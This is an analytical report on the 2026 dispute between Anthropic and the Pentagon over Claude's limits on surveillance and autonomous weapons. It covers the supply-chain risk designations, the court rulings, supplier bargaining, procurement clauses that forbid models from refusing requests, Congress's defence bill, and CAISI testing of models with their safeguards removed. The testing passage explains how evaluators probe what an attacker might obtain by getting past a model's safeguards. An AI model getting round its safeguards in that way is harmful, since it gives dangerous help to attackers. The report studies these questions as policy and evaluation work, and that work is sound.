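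The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act would imply that the company is essential to it. But they work well together as bargaining tactics. The designation would make it expensive for Anthropic to refuse the government's demands, and the Act might let the government get what it wants even if Anthropic refused.

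Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. By the logic of the bargaining example, he valued the two restrictions at billions of dollars, doubted that the penalties would last, or both.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that time.

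A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. From that moment, he wrote, companies that did business with the US military could not have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, the order could have cut Anthropic off from the computers it uses to train and run Claude.

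Several civilian agencies that had not been negotiating over autonomous weapons also quickly restricted their use of Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration suspended the models on its shared AI platform that day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Within a week, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off access too. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

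Private companies reacted before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. A government ban can therefore cost a supplier business even if it later turns out to be illegal, because cautious customers won't wait for a ruling.

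The government's lawyers later told the district court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley. A contractor could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to. These assurances removed most of the threat in Hegseth's post, but they came only after Anthropic had sued.

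### Designations under two laws

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

On 2 March, Michael signed the memo describing Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic didn't see the memo until 19 March.

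Hegseth had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) emphasised in its appeals-court brief that they give separate powers, and the differences in wording turned out to matter:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
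| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude a supplier from purchases involving national-security systems | Exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for information technology |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review these decisions |
| Result by December 2026 | Struck down | Upheld, with a request for rehearing |

Both laws require the Pentagon to decide that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The 2018 law also normally requires it to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, though it may delay this for an urgent national-security reason.

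### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under Section 3252. She expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency order to restore the measures during the appeal.

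On 27 August, Lin struck the measures down in a final ruling. The central question was whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment protects public criticism of the government, including criticism from a company that wants a government contract. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, but the government could still win by showing that it would have imposed them anyway.

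Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon's records contained no discussion of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, although the two usage restrictions had been in place for two years.

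The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin noticed that this conflicted with their argument that Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract allowed. If it could do that, signing wouldn't have removed the risk.

Lin also found that the measures went far beyond protecting military systems. Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to make every military contractor stop doing business with Anthropic or to bar the company from civilian agencies. Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a risk, and the Pentagon hadn't given it a fair chance to respond. Lin thought even a short discussion with the company could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

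Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and gained no right to sell to the Pentagon. In the bargaining example, Lin's ruling would remove most of the threatened $1 billion loss but not restore the $80 million contract.

The government pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue as proof that the measures did little harm. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. Nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared if every military contractor had been forced to choose between using Claude and working for the Pentagon.

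### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The separate designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. On 8 April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced part of the order.

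The same judges heard the full case in May. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Axios reported. Her two colleagues were more worried about relying on a technology that nobody fully understands. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

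On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had passed the law to stop hostile states and other bad actors, so the word should cover only people with bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, disagreed. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

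Under those definitions, Anthropic arranges how the product works by training Claude, and it declines to allow some of the product's functions by training Claude not to do certain things. It may do both for good reasons, but Katsas wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Henderson thought this interpreted "manipulate" too broadly. Because Congress had listed the word after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson read it as covering only deliberately subversive acts that involve deception. Anthropic, by contrast, had put its restrictions in a contract and openly insisted on them.

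The majority's best evidence is the difference in wording between the two laws. Congress wrote "an adversary" in Section 3252 and "any person" in the 2018 law, and a court should usually assume Congress changed the words for a reason. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But "any person" describes who can pose a risk, and Henderson's objection was about what that person has to do. An American company can sabotage a product, so the broader phrase doesn't show that Congress also wanted to cover honest restrictions.

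The majority's reading also covers every frontier developer. They all train their models to refuse some requests, which on this reading means manipulating a product and denying some of its functions. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a particular developer was necessary and that nothing milder would work. The court was generous to the Pentagon on that question too, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

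Henderson pointed out that if Anthropic's replacement also wanted limits, it would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, raised a similar concern about suppliers' freedom to set their own terms.

The D.C. Circuit majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic after the exclusion instead of before. It considered any mistake about notice harmless because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's evidence, responded to it and failed to change Hegseth's mind. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

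The two courts were interpreting differently worded laws, so they can disagree about how to read them without contradicting each other. Their views of the Pentagon's motives are harder to reconcile. Lin better explains the public attacks and the ban on unrelated business, which a dispute over one contract term can't justify. But the Pentagon had demanded that term for months before the dispute became public, so the D.C. Circuit better explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier.

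### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no bad motive. It objected that Hegseth had skipped advance notice by asserting urgency in a single sentence. It also argued that it had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations get before a designation, and that the judges had overlooked the Pentagon's statements about its ideology.

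In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary and argued that Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. The designation remains in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

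### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon made its decision in a day but took about seven months to carry it out:

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The President orders a phase-out within six months |
| Mid-June | The Pentagon claims to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows |
| 10 September | The Pentagon has moved about 90% of its classified work |
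| Around the start of October | The Pentagon announces that the move is complete |

The June and September figures aren't directly comparable, because one covers AI workflows in general and the other covers classified work. The percentage of work moved is also a poor guide to how difficult the rest will be to move, and the last tenth could easily contain the hardest jobs. Replacing a model that summarises documents may take an afternoon, while replacing a planning tool that several commands use may take months of testing.

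The Pentagon missed both the President's deadline in late August and its own 180-day deadline a few days later. Some use of Claude reportedly continued even after the October announcement. But the Pentagon kept operating and found other suppliers willing to do classified work, including OpenAI.

The move had costs that the Pentagon's percentages don't include. Trade associations told the district court that their members were losing contracts and having to redesign products they sold to the government. Contractors may eventually pass some of those costs on to taxpayers.

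Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Department of War, also lost access to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. News reports in April had described the NSA and NASA as starting to use an earlier version, Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, so it had more use for a model that finds software flaws than almost any other customer.

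### How much bargaining power a better model gave Anthropic

Anthropic's technical advantage probably helped it keep its two limits for about two years, though the Pentagon had little reason to challenge them until it wanted to use Claude more widely. Once the Pentagon wanted wider use, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions within a few months. Anthropic then refused to give up the two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

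Having the only frontier model on classified networks also gave Anthropic less of an advantage than it seemed. Anthropic held that position partly because its model was good and partly because the Pentagon had not yet approved its competitors. Hegseth could praise Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threaten to replace it in the same meeting because the Pentagon could approve other suppliers.

After the break, Anthropic's lead mostly delayed its replacement. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and meanwhile depended on a company it had officially called a risk. Anthropic could have pressed for better terms by threatening to stop work immediately. It offered to help with the transition instead, so the episode doesn't show how much a more ruthless supplier could have obtained.

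The Pentagon also accepted real disadvantages to remove two restrictions that had apparently caused it few problems. It may have cared more about the precedent than about surveillance or autonomous weapons. If so, a somewhat better model wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the Pentagon would still have worried that every other supplier would ask for its own limits.

Mythos shows that a supplier with a new technical lead can get a government to resume talks. On 17 April, seven weeks after the President ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model. But the talks concerned a new product that the government badly wanted, and the Pentagon continued to replace Claude.

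## Whether limits set by one supplier become rules for all

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The limits could still become a safety norm if rivals, other public buyers or legislators adopted them. Google also refused military work in 2018, and enough time has passed to see what happened to its limits.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that helped pick out objects in the footage. The company said this was for non-offensive uses, but some employees argued that the military could use the results to choose targets. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

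A few days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October it also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

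Other companies took on the Maven work that Google refused to continue. Palantir took over the central role, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on its main Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. In 2024, an official at US Central Command said Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Google's employees had correctly predicted this use, but Google's departure didn't prevent it. Palantir's Maven software later included Claude, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), so Anthropic became a supplier to the programme that Google had left.

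Google's rivals then loosened their own rules. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy, and in November Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and another senior executive explained the change by saying that countries were competing globally for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its revised principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer named any use it would always refuse.

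The pledge had lasted more than six years, and Google probably lost some contracts because of it. It may also have influenced the Pentagon, which adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 after a consultation that began soon after the Maven protest, though the Pentagon might have written them anyway. But no major competitor adopted Google's ban on weapons, and after Google left Maven, it had no say in how the project developed.

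Anthropic sold to the military but limited two uses. This gave it some influence over its customer for about two years, a kind of influence Google had given up. Both companies lost that influence once the Pentagon had other suppliers.

Google's staff also had less power by then. In 2024, the company fired about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In April 2026, several hundred employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google went ahead with it.

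### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The suppliers were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a start-up that NVIDIA backs. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements covered networks for secret data and for the most highly classified work.

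The announcement made the Pentagon look better supplied than it was. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or what it would pay. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, it was also unclear whether all eight were authorised to run their products on those networks.

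Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly provide computing infrastructure, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether a frontier developer would keep a limit on autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI are the closest substitutes for Anthropic.

Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that the Pentagon had learned "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said it had deliberately signed companies with proprietary models as well as open-source providers, which were new to the effort. An open model's licence might still forbid some uses, but if the Pentagon ran its own copy, the developer would have even less chance of detecting a breach than Anthropic had. The Pentagon was therefore becoming less constrained by any company's limits, including those of the companies it had just signed.

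Google hasn't published its contract. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in late April that the contract allowed "any lawful government purpose". It also reportedly stated that the system was not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

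If that report is right, Google's contract still covers Anthropic's two subjects, but much more weakly. "Appropriate" oversight leaves most of the judgement to the Pentagon, and a statement of what a product is intended for is weaker than a ban. The promise to adjust the filters matters more, because Google can't rely on them to enforce a limit the customer dislikes. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full discretion over its safeguards.

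Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the agreements. She told DefenseScoop that Anthropic had "paved the way" for the others by being first in classified work. Anthropic showed that a frontier model could work there, which made the Pentagon more willing to buy from companies with weaker limits. Kahn also thought that access to several models would help staff notice mistakes by comparing answers. She warned that users still needed training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

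### Do suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma?

One explanation for the weaker limits is that suppliers were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by weakening its limits, whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues described a similar collective action problem. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees described the Pentagon's tactics in similar terms in *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter published during the dispute. They thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in, and that the tactic would fail if the companies knew each other's positions.

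Suppose two companies compete for military work that will bring $100 million in profit. If both keep their limits or both drop them, they split the profit equally. If only one drops its limits, it gets all the work. Having the military observe the limits is also worth $30 million to each company, but this happens only if both companies keep them, because otherwise the Pentagon uses the more permissive supplier.

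| What the company gets | Rival keeps its limits | Rival accepts "any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its limits | $80 million | $0 |
| Company accepts "any lawful use" | $100 million | $50 million |

Accepting pays better in both columns, so both companies accept and get $50 million each. They would have gotten $80 million each if both had refused.

The result changes if the companies care more about the limits. If each values them at $60 million, each gets $110 million when both keep them, which is more than the $100 million it would get by dropping them while its rival keeps them. The best choice then depends on p, the chance that the rival keeps the limits. Keeping them yields an average of 110p (in millions of dollars), and dropping them yields 100p + 50(1 − p). Keeping them is better when p is above five sixths, or about 83%.

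If the government also punishes a company that refuses alone, costing it $40 million, the required confidence rises to 90%. A ban can therefore make companies give in even if they would all be willing to refuse together.

More suppliers make a shared limit even harder to maintain. If a company has seven rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing the Pentagon's terms, the chance that all seven refuse is only about 48%. The Pentagon needs only one of them to accept, as long as that company's model is good enough.

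Anthropic doesn't fit the first version of the game, because it refused even though it had good reason to expect another company to sign. It apparently placed a high value on staying out itself, whatever the military did with other models. In the example, a company that valued staying out at more than $50 million would refuse even when its rival accepted, provided there was no punishment.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to explain as only an effort to win military work, because a company with that sole aim would have welcomed the exclusion of its main competitor. OpenAI publicly stated the same two limits as Anthropic, told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every other developer.

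OpenAI may have believed what it said, but it also had selfish reasons to oppose the designation. The government could later use the same power against it, and many OpenAI employees sympathised with Anthropic. More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a court brief. Microsoft filed its own brief, although it later joined the eight companies.

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the government's orders against Anthropic. xAI had reportedly accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier. OpenAI therefore knew that one competitor had refused and another had already signed. Its own refusal could have preserved the limits only if the Pentagon thought xAI's Grok wasn't good enough. Its decision doesn't show what it would have done if every other developer had refused.

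Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI abandoned the limits Anthropic wanted, because they can't check how OpenAI's contract and safeguards work in classified use. OpenAI may have won the business while protecting most of those limits, or it may have publicly supported them while helping the Pentagon operate without them.

The prisoner's dilemma therefore describes the pressure on suppliers fairly well, but it is not a reliable way to infer what any one of them wants. The companies also could not easily have solved the problem by agreeing to refuse together, since that might have broken antitrust law.

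### What civilian agencies ask for

A civilian agency has no use for autonomous weapons, but it may well want to combine large databases about Americans. It could also adopt Anthropic's limits for its own reasons. But federal purchasing rules have mostly run counter to such limits.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memos on AI to federal agencies in April 2025. One covered "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect people's rights or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards, and give people a way to appeal. In the other memo, on buying AI, the office told agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission.

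These are real safeguards for the public, but the government wrote them and can waive them. They also don't cover national-security systems, where the dispute with Anthropic arose.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The budget office's memo on carrying it out, in December, requires agencies to buy language models that follow two "unbiased AI" principles:

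- **Truth-seeking:** the model should give accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into the model's answers.

Agencies have to write these principles into their contracts. They must also obtain basic documents from suppliers, including the usage policy and a description of the model, and provide a way for users to report bad answers.

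The documents may help a buyer compare suppliers' safeguards, but neutrality is much harder to test. If an agency asks a model whether a law was fair and the model gives arguments on both sides, one official may consider the answer neutral while another thinks it gives too much weight to a bad argument. A supplier that wants to keep the contract has a reason to follow the views of whoever is in office. The government was thus using its purchases to influence how developers train models, even though it objected to a developer's influence over how the military uses them.

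In March 2026, about a week after the President ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause for AI products sold through its main catalogue for federal buyers. The clause would give the government a licence to use a model for "any lawful government purpose" and forbid the model to refuse requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The agency gave suppliers until 3 April to comment, two weeks later than it had first planned.

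This proposal covers refusals that the developer has trained into the model as well as the company's usage policy. A tax office would presumably want its model to refuse to help an employee design a nerve agent, but no general law requires that refusal, so it might count as one of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would need an exception for such safeguards or a narrow definition of "discretionary".

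Other parts of the draft were protective. They would restrict what suppliers could do with government data and require them to report security incidents quickly. They would also make the company selling to the agency responsible for the developer's compliance, so a small reseller with no control over a model's training could end up promising that the model will follow the clause.

If the agency adopted the clause, the military's preferred term would also apply to civilian agencies. The clause might not change what businesses and consumers get, since a developer can train a separate model for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But a separate model costs money to build and test, and the government has paid very little for some of these products. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of their services for $1. A developer might find it cheaper to loosen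 the model for everyone, or to stop selling to civilian agencies.

### State and foreign buyers

California used its purchasing power in the opposite direction when Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials on 30 March 2026 to develop certifications for AI suppliers. Suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. Newsom also told the state to do its own review of federal supply-chain designations, so a company that loses its federal business may keep its Californian customers.

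California's order protects Anthropic from one consequence of refusing, but it doesn't require other companies to copy Anthropic's limits. California doesn't buy military planning systems, and its order can't change the Pentagon's terms for buying them.

The European Union has gone further by banning some uses of AI regardless of who supplies the model. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited "social scoring" that leads to unfair treatment, predictions that someone will commit a crime based solely on their personality or profile, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. These bans overlap with Anthropic's concern about surveillance and with OpenAI's limit on high-stakes automated decisions. But the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

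Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to assess their automated decision systems and to involve humans more as the possible harm increases. It too exempts national-security systems. Public buyers outside the Pentagon have been willing to restrict AI, but their rules come from their own laws and mostly predate the dispute. The rules also do not cover the classified work where Anthropic tried to set limits.

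### What the Senate committee adopted

Congress can bind every supplier at once. It usually sets military rules through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that nearly always passes. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft for fiscal 2027 that includes rules for military AI and autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traced most of these rules to a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority agreed to include the language.

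The draft covers Anthropic's two subjects and adds nuclear weapons:

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Allowed, if people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and can supervise and stop the system |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | Some protection, less specific than in other Democratic proposals |
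| Nuclear weapons | Not one of the two prohibitions | No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate one, but no ban on using AI for targeting |

The committee largely sided with the Pentagon on weapons. It endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it also tried to specify what "appropriate" judgement requires, which the Pentagon's directive has never clearly defined. Operators would need a way to intervene or shut a system down, a fail-safe that let them take manual control, and enough information to supervise the system. The system would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

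Under the committee's draft, a drone could still choose its own targets, but somebody would have to be able to call it off, and investigators could later use its records to examine why it attacked a particular vehicle. Those records would be valuable after a mistake but wouldn't help much during a fast attack if the supervisor had only two seconds to notice the problem.

The draft would also make the Pentagon's existing review of new autonomous weapons a legal requirement and create a register of failures and near misses. Its testing rules may be hard to carry out. They would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

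A law like this would set the same limits for every contract whose "any lawful use" clause removed the supplier's own limits, because uses that Congress forbids are no longer lawful. No one would need to renegotiate those contracts. The law would also apply to open models whose developers have no contract with the Pentagon.

### Did the dispute cause these proposals?

Several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI in the weeks before the committee finished its draft. Besides Reed and Coons, the Arms Control Association lists Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, who introduced his bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The bills came about three months after the government's orders against Anthropic and look like a response to them.

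But June is also when the committee usually writes its defence bill, so senators who want something in it have a reason to publish proposals then. Much of the content was also older. The requirement for human judgement came from the Pentagon's directive. In 2023, members of both parties had sought to ban AI nuclear launches. In 2024, the House had passed a bill to stop agencies buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, though the Senate never voted on it.

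Congress was also already adding AI rules to defence bills. The act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, many aimed at speeding up adoption and others directing the Pentagon to develop standards and policies for its use of AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the act dates from 18 December 2025, more than two months before the President's order, and required the Pentagon to report waivers of its autonomous-weapons directive to Congress.

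Lawmakers had other reasons to want more control over the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements and frustration between lawmakers and the Pentagon. Senator Kelly also wanted his work on the defence bill to do more than settle a contract dispute. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that he wanted people to retain authority over lethal force as the military used more AI.

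The dispute probably increased the number of proposals and made it easier for senators to get attention for them, but there is much less reason to think it gave senators the ideas. The draft is weakest on surveillance, which was part of the dispute, and strongest on nuclear launch, a subject the dispute didn't cover. It should be strongest on the subjects where Anthropic pressed hardest if the dispute had supplied most of its content.

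### What remains in the defence bill

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the fiscal 2027 bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft. An earlier proposal from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous systems, but also a framework for deploying new models rapidly.

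In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026) wrote that the proposals left important gaps in protecting civilians. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong limits in the final bill.

The House and Senate both released new versions on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) put the authorised total at about $1.14 trillion. The Senate committee's restrictions were not yet law, and might not become law, because differences still had to be settled.

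The section titles on procurement and research in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) don't mention human control over lethal force, nuclear launch or domestic surveillance, the subjects of the disputed limits. They do cover standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for crewless ships, and a trial of tools for securing AI systems' data. This is only weak evidence that the House rejected the Senate committee's rules, because Congress put most of the previous year's AI provisions in a later part of that year's act, on cyberspace.

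### Who should decide

The parties to the dispute disagree about whether a supplier may attach conditions to its help and, if it may not, who should set the rules. None of them says that AI companies should command the armed forces.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, favours leaving the decision to elected government. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to pay for a programme, but voters can't remove the head of Anthropic. If every supplier had its own moral rules, a commander's options would depend on which company had won the contract. Two suppliers might also interpret the same word differently. For example, one could treat a computer-generated list of suspects as intelligence analysis, while the other treated it as choosing targets.

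This argument is persuasive about operations already under way. A company should not be able to stop a lawful mission because an executive dislikes it. But "elected government" in these contracts means the Pentagon and its lawyers, who interpret laws that Congress mostly wrote before this technology existed. They often do so in secret, so voters can't judge the result. Elections also give a government authority over its own actions, but that authority doesn't include a right to any company's help. When Google refused to renew its Maven contract, it didn't overrule an elected official, and the Pentagon continued the programme.

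Anthropic justifies its refusal partly by its knowledge of its own product. It says Claude makes too many mistakes to select targets alone, much as an aircraft manufacturer might warn an air force that a plane isn't safe above a certain speed. The manufacturer wouldn't be accused of trying to take over the air force. Trade associations such as CCIA add that companies will be less willing to sell to the government if it can punish them for proposing terms it dislikes.

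The comparison with aircraft works much less well for surveillance, which Anthropic opposed because Claude might be very good at it. That objection is a judgement about how much power a government should have over its citizens, on which an AI developer has no special expertise. The developer's right to refuse must therefore rest on the ordinary freedom not to take part in something it considers wrong.

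A company's freedom to refuse a use is harder to defend if only three or four companies can build the best models. If they all refuse the same use, the government may be unable to find another supplier, and private executives will in effect have made national policy. Wei and Shu's proposal for replaceable models is meant to avoid this dependence. So far, other companies have been willing to supply what Anthropic would not, which makes Anthropic's refusal easier to justify but also means that it protected fewer people.

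The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in court, but their point that no federal statute stops agencies from buying Americans' data is an argument for legislation. A contract with one developer can't fill that gap when the agency can use another developer's model. A statute would bind every agency and supplier, and members of Congress would have to debate it in public. It would also stay in force if a company changed its chief executive, whereas Google's pledge ended when its leaders changed their minds.

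Legislation can fall short too, because Congress may pass a weak law or none at all. The Senate committee chose less specific surveillance protections than other senators had proposed. A law can also be hard to enforce on a classified network, and a later Congress can repeal it. If suppliers had to wait for Congress before refusing anything, Americans would have had no protection against the uses that current law allows.

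A supplier's refusal can work alongside a law, as long as the supplier loses no more than the contract for refusing. Congress is better placed than a supplier to decide on surveillance, because the decision affects citizens' rights and should not depend on which model an agency buys. For autonomous weapons, Congress can require human control and realistic tests, but it will also need developers to report honestly what their models can't do. Developers have a reason to withhold that information if they expect a government-wide ban for disclosing it.

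## How government testing partnerships shape official standards

A developer usually learns what a new model can do before officials do. The developer can let officials try the model early, lend them staff who understand it, and show them its own tests. Officials who later write guidance may start from those tests because they already know them. The developer can influence a standard this way without selling the government anything, though officials have more reason to study a model that millions of customers are about to use.

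The influence of testing partnerships on official standards is hard to trace. In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST advised developers to assess dangerous abilities and manage the risk before release, much as Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to do in their safety frameworks. But the government announced its first testing agreements with those companies a month later, so the agreements can't explain the draft. NIST's staff could have read the frameworks, which were public.

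### What happens under a testing agreement

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

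The developer first gives CAISI access to a model that the public can't yet use. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. If an evaluator asks the ordinary version how to make a virus more infectious and it refuses, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have answered. The unguarded version shows what an attacker might get by stealing the model or finding a way around its safeguards. Testing the safeguards themselves requires the version that customers will use.

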